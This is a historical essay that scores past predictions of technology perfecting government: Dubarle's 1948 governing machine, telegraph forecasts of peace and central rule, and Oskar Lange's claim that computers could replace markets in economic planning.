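# Past Forecasts of Government Perfected by Technology, and What They Teach About Forecasting AI in Government

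## What such forecasts claim and how they can be scored

Predictions that a new machine will perfect government go back at least to the 1790s. Engineers, politicians, economists and journalists have made them about the telegraph, the computer and the internet, and people now make them about artificial intelligence (AI). Some forecasters expected only that officials would work faster. Others expected rational decisions, honest administration or peace between nations, and a fair number warned that a machine that governs well might also govern too much. The older forecasts have had time to succeed or fail, so they are evidence about the newer ones, provided the same scoring rules apply to hopeful and gloomy forecasts.

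### A machine to govern

On 28 December 1948 the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* printed "Vers la machine à gouverner" ("Towards the governing machine"), Dominique Dubarle's review of *Cybernetics* by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. Dubarle was a Dominican friar and philosopher trained in mathematical logic (Futuribles, biographical note, *DUBARLE Dominique*). Wiener's book had named a new science of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations through feedback, in which a system uses the results of its last action to correct the next. The book had been out for two months, in English only (Triclot 2010, *La machine à gouverner*), and hardly any machines then existed that would now count as computers.

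The full French text, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), starts soberly. Dubarle wrote that one of the new American calculators could work out a shell's trajectory in thirty seconds, while a skilled person needed at least two days. He then described machines that engineers had built or might soon build, including a device that reads print aloud to blind people, an automatic bibliography covering every library in the world, a predictor for anti-aircraft guns, a machine to run a postal cheque centre, and a chess machine better than any player of average strength.

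Dubarle then turned to politics, where he suggested a machine might collect information on production and the market, allow for the average psychology of the population and the steps open to a government at that moment, and work out the most probable course of events. He thought one could then conceive of a state apparatus covering every political decision. Human affairs, he argued, allow only probable forecasts, but the gun predictor already made forecasts of that kind. It used the type of aircraft, its course so far and the fact that the pilot knew he was under fire to compute where he would most likely be next. The chess machine showed that a machine could also pick the best decision, within limits. And government resembles the games in the theory of the mathematician John von Neumann, where each player's result depends on what the others choose. A state with the machine would be the shrewdest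 player in every such game, and everyone else would have to choose between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan.

Dubarle did not recommend this. He wrote that the machine might make up for the failings of politicians "for good or for ill, who knows?", and he closed with a world city in which deliberate injustice was the only possible condition for the "statistical happiness" of the masses. He also doubted that it would come soon. One obstacle was the quantity of information, but he thought the instability of prediction was a worse one, because the rules of social life change over time, partly through people's reactions to the results so far. His example was the Gallup poll's failure to predict Harry Truman's win in that November's presidential election. He could see only two things that could keep the game stable: a public too unaware to notice that skilled players were exploiting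 it, or a public willing to leave its decisions to a privileged few.

Wiener thought the review "very penetrating" and quoted it at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). The "real danger" he saw was that a person or a group would use such machines to "increase their control over the rest of the human race". He thought the machine was far too crude to seize control by itself. Political leaders might also govern without the machine, using techniques as narrow as if a machine had devised them.

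### Five kinds of claim

The forecasts in Dubarle's short article differ so much that no single kind of evidence could settle them all, so it helps to sort them.

A *capacity claim* is a forecast that government will be able to send, store, count or process something faster or more cheaply. Dubarle made one when he wrote that engineers would soon build machines that tackled larger problems, faster and at lower cost. A *structure claim* concerns who holds power in government or how its offices are organised, as when he wrote that the machine would make the state "the sole supreme coordinator of all partial decisions". A *judgement claim* is a forecast that a machine will make the decisions of government correct, optimal or neutral. Dubarle made one cautiously when he wrote that a machine could in theory find the most favourable decision, "at least within certain limits".

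A *harmony claim* promises an end to war, faction, corruption or some other conflict. Al Gore, then the American vice president, made a mild one in March 1994, when he told a United Nations telecommunications conference in Buenos Aires that a global information network would "greatly promote the ability of nations to cooperate with each other". A *schedule claim* names a date, a share or a sum of money saved. Dubarle named none of these, but ten years after his article the American researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that the chess machine would be world champion within ten years.

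People confuse capacity with judgement more often than any other pair, probably because a faster office looks like a better one. Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the French school for senior officials, distinguished them in a 1980 *Le Monde* article that Pièces et main d'œuvre reprint beside Dubarle's. He wrote that governing machines make the people who hold them more effective, but not more thoughtful or wiser.

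Most speakers are less careful. In the text of his speech published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, Gore promised economic growth, wider participation of citizens in decisions, cooperation between nations and "a new Athenian Age of democracy", all within a few sentences. Elon University's database of old predictions about the internet includes a newspaper report of the same speech with two more promises, that families and friends would overcome time and distance and that consumers would buy and sell in a global marketplace. The marketplace now exists, and listeners who have seen one promise kept tend to trust the speaker on the rest, but the success of online shopping is no evidence about how citizens take part in government.

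Gore used the effect himself four years later, in a speech printed in ITU News (1998). He told doubters to look at Argentina, which had gone from 4 million telephone lines to more than 18 million since the Buenos Aires meeting. He added that the new system was "bringing an entire generation of Argentinians closer together", and he held out hope of "a new love of freedom and democracy". These claims are much harder to score than the growth in telephone lines, because it is hard to say what would count as evidence for them.

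Dubarle's argument has a subtler form of the same weakness. He took the success of the gun predictor as proof that forecasting human affairs was possible in theory, but the device only had to anticipate one pilot, in a known aircraft, for a short time. To his credit, he then did what few forecasters do and raised an objection to his own argument, that the rules of the game change in society.

### Scoring an old forecast

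The first step in scoring a forecast is to establish what the forecaster wrote. Anyone who scored Wiener's English version of Dubarle would be scoring a forecast that Dubarle never made. Dubarle's machine took account of the *mesures* that a government could take, meaning policy steps. The translation in *The Human Use of Human Beings* has "quantities which it is possible to measure", so a machine for comparing policies becomes one that processes measurements. Dubarle also wrote of a single government for the planet, which Wiener translated as a "human government".

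The forecaster's interests also matter. Gore was promoting a policy, and he spoke for a country that, by his own account, already depended on its information infrastructure. Dubarle, a philosopher, had less to gain, though he ended by advising the builders of cybernetics to hire some anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher. Newspapers also gain from alarm, and Triclot calls the headline in *Le Monde* sensational. Such interests do not make a forecast false, but they suggest where to look for exaggeration and are a reason to check whether the forecaster kept to the claim once the excitement had passed. Dubarle did not quite keep to his, writing in the journal *Esprit* in September 1950 that the resources for a scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

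The scorer then needs a *resolution criterion*, the observation, stated in advance, that would settle whether the forecast came true. Dubarle gave a good one for chess, which was that the machine would beat any player of average strength and never miss a mate in three moves. He gave none for the governing machine, and later readers have supplied their own. Wiener held that "a sort of machine à gouverner" was already at work on both sides of the Cold War, meaning a mechanical style of policy-making among groups of men. In 2021 Pièces et main d'œuvre, who are hostile to the whole development, declared that the machine now governs us, and pointed to the phone codes that let people into public places on green and kept them out on red. According to Triclot, the idea had stopped guiding thought about computers as early as 1950. If a forecaster gave no criterion, the scorer has to write one, preferably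 before looking at the outcome, and it should be one that readers at the time would have accepted.

Forecasts without dates raise a similar problem, because their defenders can always say that the time has not yet come. It seems reasonable to read "soon" as ten or fifteen years, as long as the scorer does so for everyone, including sceptics.

The last question is whether the outcome would have happened without the technology. This is usually easy to answer for capacity claims, since no one can compute a trajectory by hand in thirty seconds. For structure and harmony claims, the answer can determine how the forecast is scored. If two countries lay a cable between them and then stay at peace, the cause may be trade, a treaty or a common enemy. Even Gore's telephone lines are ambiguous, because he presented them as a success of privatisation. The best evidence comes from places that had either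 the technology or the outcome, but not both.

Any forecast clear enough to judge can receive one of four verdicts: it came true, it came true late, it came true in another form, or it did not come true. Simon and Newell's chess forecast came true late, since a computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997. "In another form" is the easiest verdict to abuse, so it should apply only where people got the result the forecaster described by a different route and the scorer can say what changed. Wiener's Cold War example fails that test because, without the machine, it is only a comparison. Dubarle's main forecasts score roughly as follows, using criteria supplied after the fact.

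| Forecast of 1948 | Kind | Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster machines will soon solve larger problems at lower cost | Capacity | Speed and cost of a calculation | Came true |
| A machine will run a postal cheque centre and, later, a bank's transactions | Capacity | Routine payments go through without clerks | Came true |
| An automatic bibliography will cover all the world's libraries | Capacity | One query searches most published work | Came true in another form: search engines on a network, with gaps in what they cover |
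| A state apparatus could cover all political decisions | Judgement and structure | A government takes its decisions from such a system | Did not come true, though Dubarle imagined it and did not promise it |
| The governing machine will not arrive in the very near future | Judgement, from a sceptic | No such system by the early 1960s | Came true |

### What a set of scores can and cannot show

One scored forecast is weak evidence about a new one, so it helps to count how several similar forecasts turned out. The *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one, and the *base rate* is the share of those cases in which a given outcome occurred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials promised savings by a fixed date from twenty computer systems, and six delivered them on time. The base rate for on-time savings would be 30 per cent. Someone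 judging a twenty-first promise would start from that figure and adjust it only for differences they could name between the new case and the earlier ones.

The rate depends heavily on which cases go into the class. A plan for software that rules on benefit claims could be grouped with other computer systems, other large government projects or other attempts to cut welfare spending, and each grouping might give a different rate. Wiener had raised a version of this difficulty in *Cybernetics* itself, in a passage quoted by TECFA, a unit of the University of Geneva. He wrote that the runs of statistics about society were "excessively short" and that there was little use in treating the steel industry before and after the Bessemer process, which made steel cheap, as one series. A new technology may break a series in the same way. Sorting forecasts by kind of claim helps somewhat, because a capacity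 claim about the telegraph and one about a computer call for similar proof, but it does not remove the objection.

The cases available for scoring are also biased towards failure, because historians write about striking failures and not about, say, a filing system that worked as its supplier had promised. If sixty of a hundred forecasts came true, and historians wrote about five of the successes and twenty of the failures, their readers would find a failure rate of 80 per cent when the true rate was 40. Something similar has happened on a small scale to Dubarle's article. *'French' Cybernetics* (Johnson, 2014) describes it as mainly about machines replacing humans, and people still quote the governing machine, although by Triclot's reckoning that theme fills only the last third. The postal cheque centre, about which Dubarle was right, has been forgotten. Systematic studies of forecasting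 accuracy avoid much of this bias by collecting the forecasts before anyone knows the results, which is no longer possible for forecasts made in 1948.

Vagueness does at least as much damage, because most old forecasts gave no date and no criterion, and no research can now resolve them. Suppose that 70 out of 100 forecasts are too vague to score, and that 10 of the remaining 30 came true. The success rate is one in three for the forecasts that can be scored, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent, depending on how the vague ones would have turned out had they been precise. We can't safely assume that they would have done as well as the clear ones, because forecasters tend to be exact about what they understand. Dubarle, for example, could say which checkmates his chess machine would never miss, but about the machine that would govern France he could say only that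 nothing prevented one from thinking of it.

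## The telegraph: one nation, world peace and rule from the centre

The first telegraph that people expected to change government was a line of towers that used no electricity. An operator on one tower set large wooden arms to a coded position, and an operator on the next read it through a telescope and copied it. Claude Chappe and two of his brothers finished the first French line in July 1794, with fifteen stations over the 210 kilometres from Paris to Lille. According to *France Builds Visual Telegraph*, on the engineering history wiki ETHW, the line's first telegram reported on 15 August that the French had retaken the town of Le Quesnoy.

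A year later the mathematician Alexandre Vandermonde, lecturing on political economy at the École normale, a new college for teachers in Paris, suggested that the telegraph could make democracy possible in a large population (Nordman, ed., *L'École normale de l'An III*, 1994). Jean-Jacques Rousseau and others had doubted that a large people could govern itself, because its citizens could never meet in one place to deliberate. Distance might matter less if signals could cross France in minutes.

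But the French state kept the towers for its own business. Wertheimer, in *The Telegraphed Republic*, quotes the first message that Napoleon Bonaparte sent by optical telegraph after he seized power in 1799: "Paris is quiet and the good citizens are content." The citizens could not reply by telegraph. On the fairest reading, Vandermonde's forecast did not come true. Large democracies do exist now, but they work through elected representatives, and the United States, with a larger territory than France, already had an elected Congress when he spoke.

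### One nervous system and one brotherhood

Electric telegraphs send coded pulses of current along a wire. Inventors in Britain and the United States first demonstrated them in public in 1837. *Futurism, Universalism, and the Moral Agency of the Electric Telegraph* (Bektaş, 2011) collects what people at the time expected of them.

On 16 August 1845 *The Times* of London predicted that within a few years the telegraph would bring the whole population "under one roof, and into one room". London would exchange news at once with every important point in the island, and a distant town in an emergency would learn immediately that help would arrive within twenty-four hours. Britain would become "one nervous system", with London as its brain. The forecast was unusually precise for its day, because readers could check which towns had a wire and how long a reply took. The newspaper was also modest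 about the consequences, describing the change as a revolution "not indeed political, or moral", though with important bearings on both politics and morals.

In August 1850, when engineers laid a first cable from Dover to Calais, *The Times* expected Britain and France to cooperate so closely that they would "maintain the peace of the world". The two countries had already been at peace for thirty-five years, so the long peace that followed is poor evidence that the cable helped keep it.

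At a dinner in his honour in London in October 1856, the American inventor Samuel Morse called telegraphy a project "to bind all nations of the earth" and foresaw "one great telegraphic brotherhood". He proposed changing the American motto *E pluribus unum* (out of many, one) to *E omnibus unum* (out of all, one). He argued that everyone had a duty to put aside pride and help the telegraph spread, because it would bring a firmer peace.

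In 1857, as a ship prepared to lay the first Atlantic cable, the Earl of Carlisle, the Crown's representative in Ireland, asked what excuse there could be for war when "the full explanation" could cross the ocean quicker than a lightning flash. He assumed that wars start from misunderstandings, which last because letters are slow. The War of 1812 partly supports this view. The United States declared war on Britain that June, two days after the British government announced that it would suspend the trade rules Americans most resented. But the Americans fought on for more than two years after the news arrived.

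That first attempt at an Atlantic cable failed, and so did a second. A third, in August 1858, joined Ireland to Newfoundland, and Bostonians fired a hundred guns on the Common. *The Times* wrote that the cable had "half undone the Declaration of 1776", as quoted in The Globalist's *Electrifying America* (2001), an extract from Tom Standage's history of the telegraph. An American editorial in the Walt Whitman Archive attributed the public's joy to a "sentiment of union" and held that politicians could no longer create bitterness between Britain and the United States. Preachers were more cautious. One argued in a sermon on the cable that people who talk every day cannot hate one another, but he doubted that they would become more virtuous, because knowledge often increases vice.

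The cable barely worked. Queen Victoria's ninety-eight-word greeting to President James Buchanan took more than sixteen hours to send, or about six words an hour. A second editorial, the Walt Whitman Archive's *Yesterday's Great News*, nevertheless assumed a rate of 120 words an hour and accused the journalists who had doubted the project of "owlish old-fogyism". The cable went dead on 1 September, less than a month after its completion, and some people then wrongly decided that it had been a hoax from the start. Anyone who had written off Atlantic cables altogether was also wrong, because the cable of 1866 worked reliably.

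A crisis in November 1861 tested the claim about Anglo-American friendship, while the Atlantic still had no working telegraph cable. An American warship stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* and took off two envoys of the Confederacy, the southern states then fighting the American government. Britain and the United States came close to war, but they settled the dispute by letter, and the friendship of 1858 survived without a telegraph. Each message took nearly two weeks to cross the ocean, which gave tempers time to cool.

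### Promoters, believers and a doubter

Many of these forecasters had something to sell. Morse had a telegraph business, newspapers offered their readers "instant" news, and the makers of the Atlantic cable engaged a reporter from *The Times*, William Howard Russell, as official narrator of the 1865 expedition. The cable broke, but Russell's book about the heroic enterprise still came out that year. Bektaş disagrees with historians who treat the whole literature as advertising, because some believers had no stake in the business. After seeing Charles Wheatstone's apparatus in 1840, Bishop Edward Copleston wrote in his private diary that he had hardly slept and that he expected electricity "to work incalculable change in human affairs".

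People like Copleston did not forecast better than the promoters. His own sentence is too vague to score. In 1881 the magazine *Scientific American*, which sold no telegraphs, observed that people around the world had followed President James Garfield's last illness by wire and mourned him on the same day. It looked forward to a time when this feeling of kinship would be "constant and controlling". The cable promoters, by contrast, had every reason to exaggerate but were right that a cable could work. Accuracy depended more on the kind of claim than on the motive behind it.

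William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, went from a sound capacity claim to a bad structure claim within a sentence or two. Thomson had been knighted for his work on the Atlantic cable. In 1887 he noted that Dublin could now send its grievances to London at 462 words a minute, and said this proved the "utter scientific absurdity" of any sentimental need for a separate Irish parliament. His figure may well have been right, but Irish nationalists wanted to decide things for themselves, and faster communication with London did not give them that power. Most of Ireland left the United Kingdom in 1922.

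The best-known doubter was the American writer Henry David Thoreau. In *Walden* (1854) he called the new inventions "improved means to an unimproved end". He wrote that Americans were in a hurry to build a telegraph from Maine to Texas, but people in the two states might have nothing important to tell each other. The first news through a tunnel under the Atlantic, he added, might be that a princess had whooping cough. Taken literally, this was a poor forecast. Merchants, shipowners and generals had much to tell each other, and the first news dispatch over the 1858 cable included word of peace in China, which mattered to tea and silk traders.

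Bektaş reads Thoreau metaphorically, as saying that faster messages would not make their senders wiser or better. On that reading, Thoreau's forecast was far better than Morse's. It was also less risky, because he predicted no change and never said what improvement would have proved him wrong.

### Scoring the promises

Bektaş judges that by the 1890s the telegraph had generally met its political, military and commercial promises, but that its promises of peace, unity and moral improvement remain unmet today. The scores for individual forecasts mostly match this judgment. In the table, "soon" again means within ten or fifteen years, as does "speedily". The dates for the world network come from *Strategic Implementation of the Telegraph in India*, a web page by the telegraph museum PK Porthcurno.

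| Forecast | Kind | Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vandermonde, 1795: the telegraph could make democracy possible in a large population | Structure | Citizens of a large state deliberate by telegraph | Did not come true |
| *The Times*, 1845: London will soon exchange news at once with all important places in Britain | Capacity | The main towns have a working line by about 1860 | Came true |
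| Morse, 1856: the telegraph will speedily encompass the globe | Capacity | Lines reach every inhabited continent by about 1871 | Came true late: South America joined in 1874 |
| Morse, 1856: it will be the bond of a firmer peace | Harmony | Nations with telegraph links stop fighting major wars | Did not come true: France and Prussia fought in 1870, most of Europe in 1914 |
| Sceptics, before 1858: an Atlantic cable will never be of practical use | Capacity, from sceptics | No cable carries regular traffic | Did not come true: one did from 1866 |
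| Thomson, 1887: fast messages make an Irish parliament needless | Structure | Ireland stays content with government from London | Did not come true |

The telegraph did bring a little of the predicted harmony between nations. Lines that crossed frontiers needed common rules and standards, so in 1865 twenty states founded the International Telegraph Union, which later became the agency that hosted Al Gore in Buenos Aires. But their agreement covered only telegraphs, and they still fought each other over other matters.

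The main one of Bektaş's "political" promises was that a government with a telegraph could rule from the centre. The best tests of that promise are British India and the diplomacy of July 1914.

### India, 1857 and after

Lord Dalhousie, who governed British India from 1848 to 1856, had a telegraph network built mainly for military needs. In 1854 he was delighted that messages between Calcutta and Bombay took less than a day instead of a month. Headrick (2010), in *A Double-Edged Sword*, quotes him: "what a political reinforcement this is!" By the end of 1856 the network had 4,250 miles of line and 46 offices. The army's Indian soldiers rebelled in May 1857, and Singh (2007), in *Did the Telegraph Save the British in 1857?*, reconstructs the telegraph's role in the first days.

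The rising began at Meerut, near Delhi, on the evening of Sunday 10 May. The telegraph line between the two towns had stopped working by four that afternoon. Around midnight the postmaster at Meerut sent a private telegram to Agra to stop his aunt from travelling. The lieutenant-governor there saw it and passed the news to the governor-general in Calcutta. The next morning Charles Todd, the head of the Delhi telegraph office, went out to look for the break in the line and never came back. In the early afternoon his assistant William Brendish told the office at Ambala, to the north, that soldiers from Meerut were burning the bungalows, and added, "We are off." A second assistant, J. W. Pilkington, returned later with an escort to send an official report.

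The news reached Lahore, the capital of the Punjab, on the morning of 12 May. About 600 European troops were stationed there with some 2,500 Indian soldiers. A spy reported that the Indian soldiers were about to join the rising. Robert Montgomery, the senior civil officer, suggested taking away their ammunition, but the local commander, Brigadier Stuart Corbett, decided to take all their weapons. The officers held a ball that evening as planned, to avoid suspicion, and the next morning the four Indian regiments laid down their arms on parade in front of loaded cannon.

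Montgomery afterwards credited the telegraph, under Providence, with saving the British. In 1902, members of the Telegraph Department put up an obelisk in Delhi bearing a version of his words, which the Victorian Web reproduces: "The Electric Telegraph has saved India." Singh, a retired chief signals officer, largely agrees. Professional pride may have influenced their judgment, but at Lahore the telegram did warn Montgomery and Corbett before their soldiers had heard anything, and a rider would probably have arrived too late.

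But the telegraph helped by informing the two men on the spot, not by letting the centre rule. They made the decision using their own judgement and information wired from an office whose staff were about to flee for their lives. The governor-general was in Calcutta, the Punjab's chief commissioner was away at Rawalpindi, and the commander-in-chief was at Simla, which the line did not reach, so a captain brought him the news on horseback.

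Central command by wire came later in the war. When the British attacked Lucknow in March 1858, engineers extended the line behind the advancing army, and once had it working within two hours of a building's capture. The commander-in-chief could then use a tent beside his own to communicate by telegraph with a general across the river. Elsewhere the system was in poor shape. Rebels had cut up the earlier Lucknow line and hammered the wire into bullets. *The British And The Electric Telegraph in India Part 2*, published by theheritagesite, cites the historian Deep Kanta Lahiri Choudhury's figure of under 2,500 miles in working order by January 1858. The British went back to runners, horses and camels, according to a 2011 review of his book *Telegraphic Imperialism*, and Dasgupta (2020), in *Tracing the Telecom Growth*, warns against overstating what the telegraph did that year. The telegraph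 could still have been important, because a single timely message may matter more than the length of line in working order.

Ministers in London had no part in this, since news of the rising took forty days to reach them. An overland telegraph line opened in 1865, but messages still took more than six days on average, and operators often garbled them. In 1870 a British company completed a cable route that cut the time to about six hours, and by the end of the century most telegrams took one or two hours.

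London's control did tighten, though it is hard to say how much of this was due to the telegraph. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the minister Mountstuart Grant Duff told the House of Commons in May 1869 that the home government's control over Indian spending was complete for practical purposes, because the governor-general consulted London by telegraph before any new and serious expense. That was a year before the fast cable. Grant Duff also pointed out that the governor-general was already bound by law to obey, and hoped that London would never exercise a "vexatious control". Lahiri Choudhury doubts the usual view that the 1870 link simply increased London's control. According to another review of his *Telegraphic Imperialism*, he argues that more news from India also meant more scrutiny in Parliament, which checked arbitrary interference by ministers.

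Some imperialists expected much more. In 1887 J. Henniker Heaton, a member of Parliament, argued that the post and "two or three slender wires" would spare the British Empire the fate of Rome. Headrick explains that they could not, because opponents of British rule could use them too. The network cost too much to run for officials alone, so the British opened it to the public, and rates inside India were low enough for the middle class. News of the boycott of British goods that began in Bengal in 1905 spread to other provinces by post and telegraph. Between then and India's independence in 1947, the Indian National Congress, the main independence movement, used telegrams and letters to keep its regional offices in touch while its leader, Mohandas Gandhi, was in prison.

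Headrick says that the new media made nationalism possible in so large and varied a country. That may be too strong, since his own account also includes railways, newspapers, a shared English education and racial discrimination. Bektaş thinks Headrick makes far too much of the news of Japan's victory over Russia in 1905. Still, Bektaş found the same pattern in the Ottoman Empire, where Sultan Abdülhamid II used the telegraph to dismiss and arrest governors almost immediately. The Young Turks, the movement that ended his reign in 1909, also organised by telegraph, and one of their leaders had started out as a telegraph clerk. Dalhousie was right about speed and partly right about control, but Heaton's forecast of permanence did not come true.

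### Diplomacy and July 1914

Before the telegraph, ambassadors might wait weeks or months for orders, so they often had to decide urgent matters themselves. *Under the Wire* (2003), by the US State Department historian David Nickles, examines how this changed, and a review by Steury (2004) sets out the main steps. Once a message took less than a day, foreign ministries sent instructions more often and demanded more reports. Ambassadors lost much of their freedom to act, and decisions moved to the capitals. The traffic grew, and clerks had to encode and decode each telegram. The public, which used to form its opinion after a crisis had ended, now did so while ministers were still deciding, and a library summary of the book adds that the public's influence was often belligerent. Governments also lost the weeks in which they had once explored alternatives and calmed down.

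1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914* dates the crisis from the assassination of the Austrian Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914 to Britain's declaration of war on Germany on 4 August. Austria-Hungary took twenty-five days to send Serbia an ultimatum, but then allowed only forty-eight hours for a reply. Within twelve days of the ultimatum, most of the great powers were at war.

Telegrams from late July 1914 show that envoys had become messengers for their governments. On 24 July a German ambassador passed on his government's view that other powers should leave the dispute to Austria and Serbia. When an official asked whether hostilities would follow if Serbia did not submit entirely, he avoided a direct answer and said he had no instructions, according to a telegram in Project Rastko's *The Russian Orange Book* (1914), a collection of papers that Russia published to justify itself.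 He may have been dodging the question, but the excuse was believable only because everyone knew that Berlin made the decisions. Four days later Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia in an uncoded telegram written in French, according to Advance's *The Telegram That Opened the Century's Slaughterhouse*.

The crisis also came close to a fair test of Carlisle's theory. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany and Tsar Nicholas II of Russia were cousins who wrote to each other in English as Willy and Nicky. On 29 and 30 July they exchanged personal appeals by telegraph, the kind of contact Carlisle would have wanted. CircleID's *Telegraph 1914 to Twitter 2014* (2014) argues that the exchange was so fast that messages crossed and left both sides confused. More recent historians tend to treat the telegrams as one episode among many. Although the two emperors were related and had quickly explained themselves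 to each other by telegraph, Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August.

The telegraph did not necessarily cause the war. Steury thinks speed "certainly was not the issue", given how long Austria-Hungary waited, and puts more weight on the hesitation of the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey. His argument is strong for the first twenty-five days but does not cover the last twelve. The better rival explanation for those days is that generals had planned to move their armies by railway to strict timetables, and each feared that a delay would let the enemy mobilise first. That would have put ministers under pressure even with slower mail. The same ministries had also used the telegraph during the disputes over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, and both ended in a settlement. The alarmist claim that fast messages make war hard to avoid is therefore hardly better supported than Morse's claim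 that they prevent it.

The claim that diplomacy would move to the capitals was more accurate, with limits. Publishers Weekly's notice of *Under the Wire* reports Nickles's finding that telegraphy did not always take away an envoy's autonomy, and Steury suspects that senior ambassadors complained more than they suffered. Cost was another limit. In 1866 the American secretary of state, William Seward, sent one coded telegram to France that cost $19,540.50, three times his annual salary. Rates fell, but some officials still avoided telegrams to save money. On 13 July 1914 Frank Mallett, the American vice-consul general in Budapest, reported warnings of war to Washington by letter because his superiors had told him to be frugal. The letter arrived on 27 July, the day before Austria-Hungary declared war.

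## Oskar Lange's claim that a computer could replace the market

The telegraph brought news to a capital within hours, but ministers still had to decide what to do. Planning a whole economy from the centre is a much larger version of that task, because most of what one factory makes goes into the products of others. In the 1960s the Polish economist Oskar Lange wrote that an electronic computer could do the arithmetic this requires in less than a second. He was answering his old opponents in the *calculation debate*, which began in the 1920s over whether a planned economy can allocate resources rationally without market prices.

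### Mises, Barone and the equations

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate in 1920 with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. Many socialists then expected to abolish money and the private ownership of land, factories and machines. Mises asked how their planners would find the most economical way to build a railway. One design might need more iron and another more labour, and planners cannot add tonnes of iron to hours of labour without a common unit such as money.

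The economist Allin Cottrell and the computer scientist Paul Cockshott, who defend planning, describe three methods of economic calculation that Mises considered (Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*). Planners could compare goods directly, as a farmer living alone weighs pasture against hunting, but no single mind can do that for a modern economy. They could count hours of labour, but Mises thought this would undervalue scarce raw materials and provide no sound way to compare skilled hours with unskilled ones. Or they could use market prices, as capitalists do, but prices come from owners trading with each other, and if the state owns every machine, nobody buys one. Mises allowed that a socialist country might keep a market for consumer goods, but he wrote that without prices for machines and materials, its planners would still be "groping in the dark".

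The Italian economist Enrico Barone had given a partial answer in 1908. Building on Vilfredo Pareto's work, he asked how a ministry of production should do its job in a country that had already adopted collectivism. He insisted that he was writing neither for nor against collectivism. An English version of his article follows Hayek's *Present State of the Debate* (1935) as an appendix. Barone started from a competitive market with *m* products, *n* kinds of existing capital (including land) and *n′* kinds of new capital. He counted 3*m* + 2*n* + 2*n′* unknown quantities, costs and prices, and the same number of independent equations. With 1,000 products, 100 kinds of existing capital and 50 kinds of new capital, there would be 3,300 unknowns and 3,300 equations.

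In principle, a ministry could solve the same equations and do without the market. Having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee that a sensible solution exists, or that there is only one, but later economists mostly accepted the parallel between ministry and market. Barone also took as known the stock of capital, the amount of each input that every product needs, and what people would buy and save at any given set of prices.

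The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek and his London colleague Lionel Robbins accepted the logic but held that solving thousands of simultaneous equations was impossible in practice. Hayek was more guarded in 1935 than his reputation suggests. He thought it "highly unlikely" that anyone would find a way to plan production without great loss, but he did not rule it out. He even hoped someone would find one, because the world was bent on planning and he feared economic decay.

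Lange replied in 1936 and 1937 that nobody needed to solve the equations on paper. A planning board would announce a price for every machine and material. Factory managers would treat those prices as fixed, choose the cheapest mix of inputs, and expand output until one more unit cost as much to make as it would sell for. If managers asked for more steel than the steelworks offered, the board would raise the price, and if steel piled up, the board would lower it. After enough rounds, supply would match demand everywhere, and the final prices would solve Barone's equations. The French economist Léon Walras had described markets as working this way and called the process *tâtonnement* ("groping").

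Hayek still considered this planning. He used the word for any authority that prescribes quantities, methods or prices, as an excerpt reprinted in Mises Daily's *Socialist Calculation* shows. He objected that a board could never change its prices as quickly as traders do. The American economist Don Lavoie, who reopened the debate in 1985, added that factories have to keep working while the board is still searching for the right prices. If orders for steel exceed the supply in the third round, some factory must go without, and Lange had no rule for deciding which. Despite Hayek's objection, the standard histories written soon after the Second World War declared Lange the winner.

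### "So what's the trouble?"

Lange returned to the subject in "The Computer and the Market", a short essay published in 1967, two years after his death. He wrote that if he were making his old argument again, his answer to Hayek and Robbins would be "so what's the trouble?", because an electronic computer could solve the equations "in less than a second". He now saw the market as a clumsy computing device from before the age of electronics. It works slowly and overshoots, as when a high price for pork leads farmers to raise too many pigs, and it may never settle. Every price change also makes some people richer and others poorer, and the losers may resist the adjustment. He thought a computer had none of these faults, and that its builders could make sure it reached an answer.

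Cottrell and Cockshott, like most people who quote the essay, stop at about this point, but Lange went on to list the merits of the market. Even the most powerful computers had limited capacity, he wrote, and some economic processes involved too many goods, or equations too difficult, for any computer to handle. In other cases a large enough machine might cost too much. Planners would then have to fall back on the market, which had "a much broader working capacity".

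He also pointed out that socialist countries already sold consumer goods through markets, and he saw no point in replacing those markets with another accounting device. A computer could forecast what would happen in the shops, but the forecast would have to be confirmed by what actually happened there.

Lange expected computers to be most useful in long-term investment, where he thought they would do a job that markets had never done. Prices reflect current conditions, which a large investment changes. For example, there is no demand for television sets until somebody has built a television industry. He therefore wanted governments to use computers to work out how to reach a goal, such as the fastest growth of national income over some period. Choosing the goal would remain a matter of policy.

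The whole essay therefore contains a confident capacity claim and a much more tentative structure claim. Lange named neither a machine nor a number of equations, so scoring the capacity claim requires choosing a test. Solving 1,000 linear equations seems a fair one, because he was answering an objection about thousands of equations and thought linear approximations were good enough for a great many problems. The standard method takes about 670 million arithmetic operations, or eleven minutes at a million operations a second, a high speed for the mid-1960s. A modern laptop can finish in about a hundredth of a second. Lange's forecast came true late, and the sceptics' forecast that nobody would ever solve thousands of equations was wrong.

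### A plan for two plants

A very small economy is enough to show what the computer would be solving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a steelworks uses up 0.2 tonnes of steel and 0.4 tonnes of coal for every tonne of steel it makes. A mine uses 0.3 tonnes of steel and 0.1 tonnes of coal for every tonne of coal. The planners want 12 tonnes of steel and 18 tonnes of coal left over for everyone else. If *x*₁ is the total output of steel and *x*₂ the total output of coal, then

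*x*₁ = 0.2*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ + 12

*x*₂ = 0.4*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ + 18

Economists write this as *x* = *Ax* + *d*, where *A* is the table of input needs and *d* is the list of final demands. The solution is 27 tonnes of steel and 32 tonnes of coal. The two plants use 15 tonnes of the steel and 14 tonnes of the coal, which leaves 12 and 18 tonnes to meet final demand.

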